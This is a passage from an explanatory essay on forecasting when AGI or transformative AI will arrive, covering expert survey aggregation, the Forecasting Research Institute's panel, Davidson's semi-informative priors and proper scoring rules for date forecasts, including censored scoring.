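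The cumulative probability of a gamma distribution also approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a belief that the event may never happen. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, faced this problem in a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. They interpreted any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the numerical analysis. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave such an answer for AI that can do 99% of the tasks for which people are paid, so the published median of 50 years covers only those who expected it to happen.

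### Combining people

Averaging the dates doesn't work because a few enormous answers can dominate the mean. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked when HLMI would be 50% likely gave a mean answer of 1,310 years and a median of 20. AI Impacts instead averages the probabilities. For each year, it uses every respondent's fitted curve to find the chance that HLMI has arrived by then, and takes the mean. These means form the combined curve, which reaches 50% in 2047, the published date.

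Disagreement between respondents makes this curve wide. For HLMI it reaches 10% by 2027 but 90% only by 2186, because it can't reach 90% until many of the most sceptical respondents consider HLMI likely. Adamczewski tried the median probability for each year instead, which gives a narrower curve because it ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. He chose the median mainly for convenience and had very little confidence that it was better. It describes the typical respondent, so the mean is more suitable for a reader who thinks any of the respondents might be right.

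The geometric mean of the odds is a third method, and it gives extreme answers much more influence. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person changes 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric method gives 1.0%. The geometric method fails if anyone says exactly 0% or 100%, and many respondents did. Other methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions, whereas AI Impacts counts everyone equally.

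No single curve shows how much the respondents disagree. When Adamczewski combined the questions on tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The narrow band that AI Impacts draws around its average curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, not this range of answers. The band shrank in 2023 because more people responded, even though their opinions hadn't converged.

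### A panel that votes on whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute instead uses agreement among its panelists as the resolution criterion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the panel as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with members of the public for comparison. In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did.

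The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as employing a person to do the same work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

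News reports can easily drop the condition. If there is an 80% chance of agreement this century and half of that probability falls by 2050, the overall chance is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is therefore around 2057, seven years later than the headline date. This calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians from separate questions, and different people may have determined each median.

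The Institute's definition is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways, since it excludes physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. The panel's date is still later than AI Impacts' 2042. The Institute requires a product on sale and a majority of a varied panel. Its question also mentions occupations, and respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave much later dates when the question did so. The respondents differ too, so the two dates alone don't show how much of the gap reflects real disagreement about AI.

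### The dispute over the scenario question

An earlier question to the same panel shows how a vote can distort a forecast. In 2025 the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, and the Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of that scenario.

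The writer titotal pointed out that the two claims differ. Suppose one panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and that everyone would recognise it if it did. She therefore expects it to get 23% of the votes on average. Another panelist is sure that progress will be moderate but thinks 23% of his colleagues will call it rapid. Both answer 23%, so the survey can't distinguish their views.

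The Institute changed its text after the criticism. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. According to a summary of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the Institute defended using questions it could later score and maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings. Titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions that can be scored.

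Another critic objected to the choice of scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* notes that panelists had only three options, with none for progress that falls short of all three. A panelist who expected very little progress by 2030 had to count it as "slow", although that scenario already included considerable advances. The Institute had asked for the best match, so "slow" covers such cases, but a reader who sees only the percentages may think the panelists expect everything in the "slow" description.

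The 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion over shares, because a majority vote either happens or doesn't, and a panelist can give it a probability. Because a panel decides the outcome, her answer still depends partly on how she thinks other people will apply the definition, but the vote gives a definite outcome on a question that no instrument can settle.

### A forecast from years without success

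A forecaster can also start with how long people have tried to build AGI without succeeding. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, developed such a model in 2021 and called its results "semi-informative priors" because they use little information about AI itself. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the model.

Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The simplest rule for such problems comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. But a founder of the field who applied this rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson replaced the 2 with a larger number N,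 so the chance starts at 1/N and falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures.

To find the chance of success within m more years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them. Every numerator after the first cancels with the denominator before it:

(N+n−1)/(N+n) × (N+n)/(N+n+1) × … × (N+n+m−2)/(N+n+m−1) = (N+n−1)/(N+n+m−1)

The chance of at least one success is 1 minus this, or m/(N + n + m − 1). Counting from 1956, 65 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2021 (n = 65), and the end of 2036 is 15 years later (m = 15). If N is 300, the chance of AGI by then is 15/379, or about 4%. The table shows the result for other values of N.

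| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI from 2022 to 2036 | Years from 2021 until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 18.5% | 66 |
| 1 in 25 | 14.4% | 89 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.4% | 164 |
| 1 in 300 | 4.0% | 364 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 1,064 |

When N is much larger than 65, the years of failure hardly matter and the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of N. Davidson chose N by looking at how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical problems had taken, so his forecast depends on which of them he considered similar. Epoch AI's explanation gives his first-year chance as 4%, but that would make the result for 2036 about 14%. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives the 4% shown for 2036 in the explanation's table of results.

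The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson counted each 1% rise in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial, the central estimate for 2036 became 8%. It became 15% when he instead counted each 1% rise in the computing power that developers used for the largest AI system, because computing power was growing so fast that a few years contained many trials. He gave the three versions equal weight, and after some further adjustments his overall estimate was 8%.

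The model is useful for showing what a long run of failure implies on its own. With N at 300, four more years without AGI, from 2022 to 2025, reduce the chance of AGI in the following year only from 1 in 365 to 1 in 369. So decades of disappointment aren't strong evidence that AGI is far away. But the model doesn't account for the very large improvements in AI during those four years. Davidson acknowledged that it leaves out evidence about how close AI is to the goal. He also thought its near-term probabilities were too high in 2021, because AI was still far less capable than AGI.

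### How a causal model gets its width

A causal model uses the evidence that Davidson set aside. The forecaster specifies what drives progress, gives each input a probability distribution, and has a computer calculate the date thousands of times, drawing new input values each time. The spread of the resulting dates depends on the inputs' ranges and on the equations that connect them.

The *AI 2027* model based on time horizons shows how much the equations matter. The earlier calculation used a 10-year horizon, started from 15-minute tasks and left out the model's other adjustments. The table repeats it for both ends of Lifland's 80% interval and for an unlimited horizon.

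| Horizon needed | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |
| No limit | never | 45 months |

The longest of the finite horizons is 14,400 times the shortest. With steady doubling, the wait for the longest is only 2.5 times the wait for the shortest, because each doubling adds as much to the horizon as all the earlier ones together. With accelerating doubling, the waits differ by only 13 months. The successive doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.6 months and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so AI would reach any horizon within that time.

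In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the model that concentrated on this feature. He objected that the accelerating curve becomes infinite within a few years almost regardless of where it starts, and that too little evidence supported including it. The arithmetic supports the first objection. If AI had started with one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, it would reach a 10-year horizon only about five months later in the accelerating version, compared with 44 months later in the steady version.

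Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms but defended the idea of acceleration. He argued that an AI that can do everything people can do could handle tasks of any length, so its horizon must become unlimited at some point, which can't happen through steady doubling. This is a reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it doesn't establish that the steepening had already begun in 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the forecast date depends on both.

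The probability of early dates depends largely on the weight given to acceleration, so the case for acceleration is the first input to check when judging those dates. In the simplified calculation, the accelerating version always produces a superhuman coder within 45 months. The steady version does so only if the necessary horizon is below about six weeks, which has a 12% chance if Lifland's range for it is lognormal. Lifland puts 45% on each version, which makes the chance of a superhuman coder within 45 months about 50%. With all the weight on steady doubling, it would be 12%.

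### Intervals that are too narrow

The input ranges in such a model are usually someone's judgement, and people who state a range directly tend to make it too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), the economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey examined more than 13,300 forecasts of American stock market returns that financial executives made over ten years. The executives gave 80% intervals, but the actual return fell inside them only 36% of the time. If their errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the intervals would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the outcomes.

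Experiments with general-knowledge questions have found the same tendency. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people to estimate quantities, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, by giving a range that they were a given percentage sure contained the answer. Some groups' ranges were 40% as wide as good calibration required. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two answers, so the overconfidence comes partly from the task of stating a range.

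In *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010), Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and asked people for the probability of each. This reduced overprecision considerably, apparently because people had to consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored. The same people also gave better ranges afterwards when asked for one directly.

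Respondents to AI Impacts' fixed-probability question in effect give an 80% interval. For full automation of labour, the median ends of that interval were 40 and 100 years. Respondents who were given fixed years instead typically put only a 10% chance on it happening within 50 years. The experiments are a reason to doubt the 40-to-100-year interval, but they can't show how much wider it should be, because they used questions with known answers or outcomes that arrived within a year or so. Nobody has measured overprecision for the date of HLMI.

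### Allowing for a wrong model

Even a model with properly wide inputs gives no probability to dates that its equations rule out. A forecaster can allow for this by giving some weight to a fallback that doesn't share the model's assumptions. Suppose a causal model has a median of 5 years and an 80% interval from 2.6 to 9.5 years, and the forecaster gives it 80% of the weight and Davidson's yearly model, with N at 300 and 65 failed years, the other 20%. The 10th percentile only moves from 2.6 to 2.8 years and the median from 5 to 5.8, but the 90th percentile moves from 9.5 to 364 years.

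Doubt about a model that predicts early arrival therefore mainly lengthens the late tail. The weight and the fallback are judgements, and in this example they almost entirely determine the 90th percentile. A different fallback could have lowered that percentile to a few decades while barely changing the chance of arrival in the next three years.

Forecasters often make this allowance informally. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the dates up to 2045 on measured trends and specific ways progress might speed up or stall. He leaves the remaining 25% for after 2045, mostly because "maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because some informed people expect much slower progress.

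## Scoring a forecast after the event

Once an event has happened, or a deadline has passed without it, a judge can score each forecast by comparing it with the outcome. Forecasters who know the scoring rule may change what they say. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening by a deadline. The judge counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and her penalty is the gap between that number and the probability she stated. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). If she says 100%, it is only 0.30, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

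A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by stating something other than what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if doing so always worsens her expected score. Three strictly proper scores are in common use.

### The Brier score

The Brier score applies to yes-or-no questions and squares the gap. If p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0, the penalty is (p − o)². A forecaster whose true belief is q expects a penalty of

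q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so she gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. The score also improves when calibrated forecasts become sharper. In the earlier rain example, both forecasters were calibrated, but the one who always said 22% would average 0.172, while the one who said either 70% or 6% would average 0.095.

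Average scores are comparable only on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Weather forecasters often report a skill score instead, which is the percentage by which a forecaster's penalty is lower than a reference forecast's. The second rain forecaster's skill is 45% against the constant 22% forecast. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. They add that with the Brier score, the gain from reporting a probability the forecaster doesn't believe becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

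### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a forecast of a date, it is ln f(x), where x is the date of the event and f(x) is the height of the forecaster's probability density curve at that date. A higher logarithmic score is better, whereas a lower Brier score is better.

A short proof shows that the log score is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the possible outcomes have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, but states p₁, p₂ and so on. By being honest instead, she would raise her expected score by

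Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ − Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only when z is 1. The gain from honesty is therefore at least

−Σ qᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ = 1 − 1 = 0.

Statisticians call this gain the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is zero only if every pᵢ equals qᵢ. For continuous distributions, integrals replace the sums.

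The log score and the Brier score treat small probabilities very differently. Suppose one forecaster gave a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gave it 0.1%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% has a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity, so her average log score will stay at minus infinity however well she forecasts later.

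Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that helps a judge choose between the Brier score and the log score. Suppose planners can buy full protection against a loss for a fraction c of that loss. Each planner should buy it if the probability of the event is above c. If every value of c is equally common among planners, their average costs rank forecasters exactly as the Brier score does. The log score gives the same ranking as average costs when planners are distributed in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), which makes extreme values of c much more common. Planners who can protect themselves for 1% of the loss then count about 25 times as much as those who would have to pay 50%. This is one reason to use the log score for catastrophes, since people often consider cheap precautions against unlikely disasters.

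### The continuous ranked probability score

The log score gives no credit for a near miss. If all of a forecaster's probability lies between 2029 and 2031 and the event comes in 2032, she scores minus infinity, the same as someone who was certain of the 2090s. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the distance into account. It is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ x})² dt,

where F(t) is the forecaster's probability that the event happens by time t. The other term is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. At each t, the squared gap is the Brier score for the question of whether the event will happen by t, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. The result is a number of years, and lower is better.

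If a forecast includes a 10% chance of "never", its F levels off at 0.9. After the event, the squared gap therefore never falls below 0.01, and the total over all future deadlines is infinite. A judge can avoid this by counting only deadlines within a fixed period chosen in advance, such as 100 years.

Someone who gives only a date d in effect puts all her probability on it. Her F jumps from 0 to 1 at d, so the squared gap is 1 between d and x and 0 everywhere else. Her CRPS is therefore the absolute error |d − x|, the number of years by which she was wrong. This lets a judge compare dates and distributions on one scale. A forecaster who believes the earlier lognormal distribution, with a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1, expects a CRPS of 8.6 years if she publishes the whole distribution and 11.3 years if she publishes only the median.

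### Which date to score

If the judge uses absolute error, the best single date for a forecaster to give is her median. Moving the date a year later reduces the error by a year if the event comes after it and adds a year if the event comes before it, so the best date is the one the event is equally likely to precede or follow. If the judge squares the error, very late arrivals count for much more, and the best date is the mean. The table shows how the forecaster expects each of the three dates she could honestly report to score.

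| Date reported | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mode, 3.7 years | 13.2 | 631 |
| Median, 10 years | 11.3 | 509 |
| Mean, 16.5 years | 12.6 | 467 |

If three people held this belief but each reported a different one of these dates, and the event came in year 4, the person who reported the mode would look far more skilful than the other two.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) showed that a constant guess can score better than an informed forecast, depending on the error measure. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. A statistician knew how the values arose and reported the true mean for each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist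 had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The optimist had the lowest error when it was measured as a fraction of the forecast.

The statistician had the best information but reported the wrong summary for two of the three measures. The asset's distribution was so lopsided that its median was less than half its mean. Gneiting added a forecaster who had the same information but reported the best number for each measure, and that forecaster's absolute error was 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

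Gneiting concluded that a judge must either tell forecasters the scoring method in advance or ask for a specific summary, such as the median, and use a score that matches it. Other percentiles also have matching scores. For the 10th percentile, the judge can penalize each year the event comes before the stated date nine times as heavily as each year it comes after. The same nine-to-one ratio made the 10th percentile the best deadline for the safeguard in the earlier example.

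Public predictions about AI rarely meet Gneiting's condition. Amodei gave the date he thought most likely, while Erdil gave a date by which he thought arrival was as likely as not. Even if they had defined the event the same way, comparing how many years each was off would be unfair.

A forecast of the most likely date, or mode, is especially hard to score. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no scoring rule makes the mode the best report for every smooth distribution with a single peak. Their proof uses pairs of distributions that are almost flat over the same period, each with a slight peak in a different place. Because the two are so similar, any date has almost the same expected score under both, yet a different date would have to score best under each.

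A judge can avoid this problem by dividing time into calendar years and giving a point only for naming the right one. A forecaster then does best by naming the year she thinks most likely. But someone who misses by one year gets the same score as someone who misses by thirty.

### Two forecasters and one event

Suppose forecaster A gives a normal distribution centred on year 5 with a standard deviation of 1 year. Forecaster B gives the lognormal with a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1. The table shows their scores if the event happens in year 5 or year 8.

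| | Event in year 5 | Event in year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A's log score (higher is better) | −0.9 | −5.4 |
| B's log score | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| A's CRPS in years (lower is better) | 0.23 | 2.44 |
| B's CRPS in years | 3.86 | 2.84 |

A does better on both scores if the event comes in year 5. If it comes in year 8, her forecast is off by three standard deviations, which lowers her log score by 4.5 points (3²/2). B never scores very well or very badly in these cases because his probability is spread over decades.

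The two scores rank A and B differently for an event in year 8. B wins on the log score because his density there was 11 times A's. A wins on the CRPS because her whole distribution was only about three years early, while B had put 24% of his probability beyond year 20. Both scores are proper, so each gives forecasters a reason to be honest, but proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Someone who wants to know which distribution the outcome supports should use the log score, since the difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the densities. A judge who cares how far off the forecasts were in years has a reason to prefer the CRPS, but choosing the score after the event would let him decide which forecaster wins.

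The result also depends heavily on chance. A gets the better log score if the event comes between about year 3.1 and year 7.0, which would happen 24% of the time even if B's distribution were exactly right.

If the event came in year 8, that would be strong evidence against A's distribution for this event, since she gave only about a 1-in-740 chance of its coming so late. But, as with Kokotajlo's interval, one outcome can't show who was calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who made 740 forecasts like A's would expect about one such surprise, and B's 80% interval would have contained almost any date he and A were likely to argue about.

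### Testing calibration over many forecasts

Testing calibration across forecasts of different things requires a common measure. The usual one is the probability integral transform (PIT), F(x), where F is the forecaster's cumulative distribution function and x is the actual outcome. It gives the outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution. If the event comes in year 8, the PIT is 0.999 for A and 0.41 for B.

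Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a U-shaped histogram, with too many values near 0 and 1, often means that the distributions were too narrow. A hump in the middle means that they were too wide, and a slope means that they were consistently too early or too late.

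The earlier simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, in which a poorly informed forecaster passed this check, also included another forecaster, who hands each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always half a standard deviation too high, another's half a standard deviation too low, and the third's 30% too wide. None of them gives the right distribution, but their errors almost cancel out in the histogram, and the 90% intervals still contained 89.5% of the outcomes. The fault did show in the log score, which averaged −1.52, compared with −1.41 for a forecaster who gave the right distribution every time. A proper score is therefore worth using as well as a calibration check.

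A simpler check is to count how many outcomes fall inside the stated intervals. The number of forecasts needed depends on how large an error the judge wants to detect. The engineering statistics handbook from NIST, the American standards institute, gives a formula for the necessary sample:

N ≥ ((z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/δ)².

Here p₀ is the share of outcomes that calibrated intervals would contain, p₁ is the share that the miscalibrated ones actually contain, and δ is the difference. The judge sets z₁ by how often he is willing to fail a calibrated forecaster, and z₂ by how often he wants to detect a miscalibrated one. In a two-sided test, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% chance of failing a calibrated forecaster, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a miscalibrated one.

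Suppose someone's 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes. The formula gives 36 questions to detect this, or 41 with a correction for small samples. Calibrated intervals would contain about 29 of the 36 outcomes, and these would contain about 22. Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. The judge would need 137 if the intervals contained 70% of outcomes, and 528 if they contained 75%. The judge would need about 980 questions to tell whether events that a forecaster calls 1% likely happen 2% of the time.

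### Questions with a common cause

These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the forecaster's success on another. Suppose someone gives 80% intervals for 36 AI test scores at the end of next year. If a new training method improves every system at once, most of the scores may rise above her intervals. She would appear to have made dozens of mistakes, when her only mistake was not anticipating the new method. If progress is steady, nearly all 36 scores could fall within her intervals, and she would look careful even if she had only been lucky about the pace of progress.

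Suppose that whether her interval contains the outcome on one question has a correlation of ρ with whether it does on any other. Then n questions provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Her 36 questions are equivalent to 8 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and to about 3 if ρ is 0.3. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in the first case and 3.3 in the second. If ρ is above about 0.03, no number of such questions can provide as much information as 36 independent ones.

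Overlapping periods cause a similar problem. Gneiting and colleagues assessed 5,136 forecasts of wind speed at an American wind farm, each made two hours ahead. Even perfect forecasts can miss together in neighbouring hours, because the periods they cover overlap by an hour. The overlap is much larger if an organisation forecasts AI progress ten years ahead every January, since each forecast shares nine of its ten years with the next. Thirty such forecasts cover only about four separate decades.

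A judge can get more independent evidence by choosing questions from unrelated subjects, such as elections, epidemics and commodity prices. But good calibration on those subjects may not carry over to AI, as Sarma and colleagues warned.

### Grading only the disasters

Even with many independent questions, a test of forecasters can mislead if it counts only the cases in which something dramatic happened. The public often judges forecasts this way. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter because they had not warned the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

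*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes these cases and explains why judging forecasters only after a disaster is misleading. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and happens once in a century. One forecaster says 1% every year and another says 100%. Over the century, their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0099 and 0.99. In the year of the disaster alone, they score 0.98 and 0. Forecasters who know that people will check their record only after a disaster do best by always predicting one.

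Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes drawn from a bell curve. One forecaster knew everything knowable in advance about each outcome, and this knowledge accounted for a third of the variation. A second knew only the long-run spread of outcomes. An "extremist" knew as much as the first but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average absolute error, all outcomes | Average absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
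|---|---|---|
| Best informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Knows only the long-run spread | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scored by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. Using full distributions didn't solve the problem. The extremist also had the best log score and CRPS when Lerch and colleagues counted only the highest outcomes. The effect disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable, because a well-informed forecaster then anticipated the extreme cases too.

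A judge can safely select cases by what the forecaster said. For example, he could count how many disasters occurred in the years when she gave one at least a 20% chance. He can also give more weight to extreme outcomes without discarding the quiet years. For a forecast of pandemic deaths, he would score her probability of exceeding each threshold above, say, a million deaths, and do so every year, whether or not a pandemic occurred. This is a weighted version of the CRPS, and it remains proper because the judge chooses the thresholds before he knows the outcome. When Lerch and colleagues applied such a score to the highest 5% of the range, the extremist came last again, with a score of 0.575.

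The two honest forecasters, however, scored 0.018 and 0.019, almost a tie. Outcomes in that range were rare, so knowing more about each case made little difference to the average. In further simulations, weighted scores were generally no better for identifying the more accurate of two forecasts than ordinary scores applied to every case.

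## Judging a forecast while the event has not happened

Most forecasts of transformative events have no final score yet, because the events haven't happened. But the time that has passed without them is still evidence about the forecasts. If an event hasn't happened five years after a forecast, we know the wait is longer than five years, but not how much longer. Statisticians call this right-censoring. It is common in medical studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends, and statisticians have adapted scoring rules to handle it.

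### Scoring "not yet"

If the event hasn't happened by time c, the only change to the log score is that the forecaster is scored ln S(c), the log of the probability she gave to the event not happening by then.

In the earlier example, forecaster A's distribution was narrow and centred on year 5, while forecaster B's was a wide lognormal with a median of 10 years.

| Nothing has happened by | A's probability of "not yet" | A's score | B's probability of "not yet" | B's score |
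|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 98% | −0.02 | 89% | −0.1 |
| Year 5 | 50% | −0.7 | 76% | −0.3 |
| Year 7 | 2% | −3.8 | 64% | −0.4 |

B overtakes A shortly after year 4. At year 5, A's central date, B's lead is still small because B gave "not yet" only 1.5 times the probability A did. By year 7 the ratio is 28, which is strong evidence against A's distribution even though the judge still does not know when the event will come.

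These scores are provisional. If the event happens in year 8, A finishes on −5.4 and B on −3.0, so A's deficit shrinks from 3.3 to 2.4. It shrinks because A's distribution, once year 7 has passed without the event, implies that the event is imminent.

Until the event happens, the score also favors late forecasts, which is the opposite of the bias from grading only disasters that occurred. Someone who says "never" earns zero, the best possible score, until the day the event happens, and then drops to minus infinity. Judging forecasts of a single event before it happens can therefore expose people who expected it too soon, but not people who expect it too late.

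### When a censored score is proper

In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that the censored log score is proper under two conditions. First, the time when observation stops must be independent of the event's date, given the information the forecast uses. Second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the forecast must be finite, which rules out forecasts that give no probability to dates when the event could occur. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) proves that the score is strictly proper, also under regularity conditions on the distributions.

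A judge who fixes the review date in advance meets the first condition. That condition is harder to meet for forecasts that assume something about the world. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed it down, nobody could observe when AI would otherwise have reached a milestone, so a judge would have to end the scoring period on the day the slowdown began. Governments seem most likely to intervene when very capable AI looks close, so the scoring period would tend to end just before the event, and the score would wrongly favour people who expected it late.

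Some other scores can reward a false forecast. The survival-CRPS, an adaptation of the CRPS, adds up the squared gaps only until the review date if the event hasn't happened, but includes later dates if it has. Rindt and colleagues pointed out that a forecaster can improve her score by claiming that the event is certain to happen by the review date. If it doesn't, the score doesn't penalize her certainty about later dates. In their numerical example, the true distribution scored 3.9 and a false one 1.6, where lower is better. The censored log score ranked the two correctly.

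In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) give a general fix, which is to cut the forecast off at the review date before scoring it. For the CRPS, the judge adds up the squared gaps only up to that date, whether or not the event has happened. At year 7, this gives A a penalty of 1.5 years and B a penalty of 0.3 years.

A score computed before the event has happened cannot test what a forecaster said about later dates. If two people give the same probabilities up to year 7, but one expects the event in year 8 and the other expects it never to happen, they have the same score at year 7. Jonkers and colleagues prove more generally that a strictly proper censored score identifies the true distribution only over the period in which the judge might still be observing.

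### Counting only the questions that have resolved

Scoring only the date questions with a known answer biases the result, because early events resolve first. Suppose a judge has 100 independent questions for which B's lognormal is exactly right. After five years, about 24 of the events will have happened, with a median wait of 3.1 years, and all of them will have come before B's median of 10. A judge who scored only those 24 would conclude that B expects events far too late, even though he gave each of the 100 events a 24% chance of happening by year 5 and about 24% did.

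Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, discusses the 30-year earthquake probabilities that the US Geological Survey published for California in 2008. The survey gave less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in the area where the Ridgecrest earthquakes reached 7.1 in 2019. That forecast looks like a mistake already, while the areas that stay quiet can't count in the survey's favour until 2038. Lehmann also simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. These forecasts appeared too low at every check made before the last deadline had passed.

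Lehmann measured this bias in 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by August 2024 on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Only 35 had deadlines after that month, including one on whether the US government would relist the gray wolf as threatened or endangered before 2030. All 35 events had happened, because the questions could not resolve "no" before their deadlines. Including them raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

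The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline is in the future, even if its answer is already known. Metaculus makes such an adjustment in its public record. Lehmann prefers to collect full probability distributions over when each event will happen. A judge can then use every question by reading off the probability that the event would have happened by today.

Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* shows how much counting unresolved questions can change the conclusion. Dillon found 41 Metaculus questions that asked when something would happen in AI. Seven had resolved. Six of those resolved earlier than forecast, including five that resolved before the community's 25th percentile. On their own, these results suggest that forecasters had underestimated the speed of AI. Dillon then checked how many of the 41 questions the community had expected to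 resolve by then.

| Community's probability of resolution by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

The 11 questions in the last three rows should have produced about six to eight resolutions, but they produced four. If anything, the forecasters had expected progress too soon. Dillon considered this weak evidence, partly because one of the unresolved questions in the last row arguably should have resolved. He found a similar result for 41 yes-or-no questions with fixed deadlines, which avoid the bias. The median forecasts implied that about 17 of those developments would happen, and 11 did. But a general slowdown in AI could have affected many of the questions at once.

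### Why a median should slip

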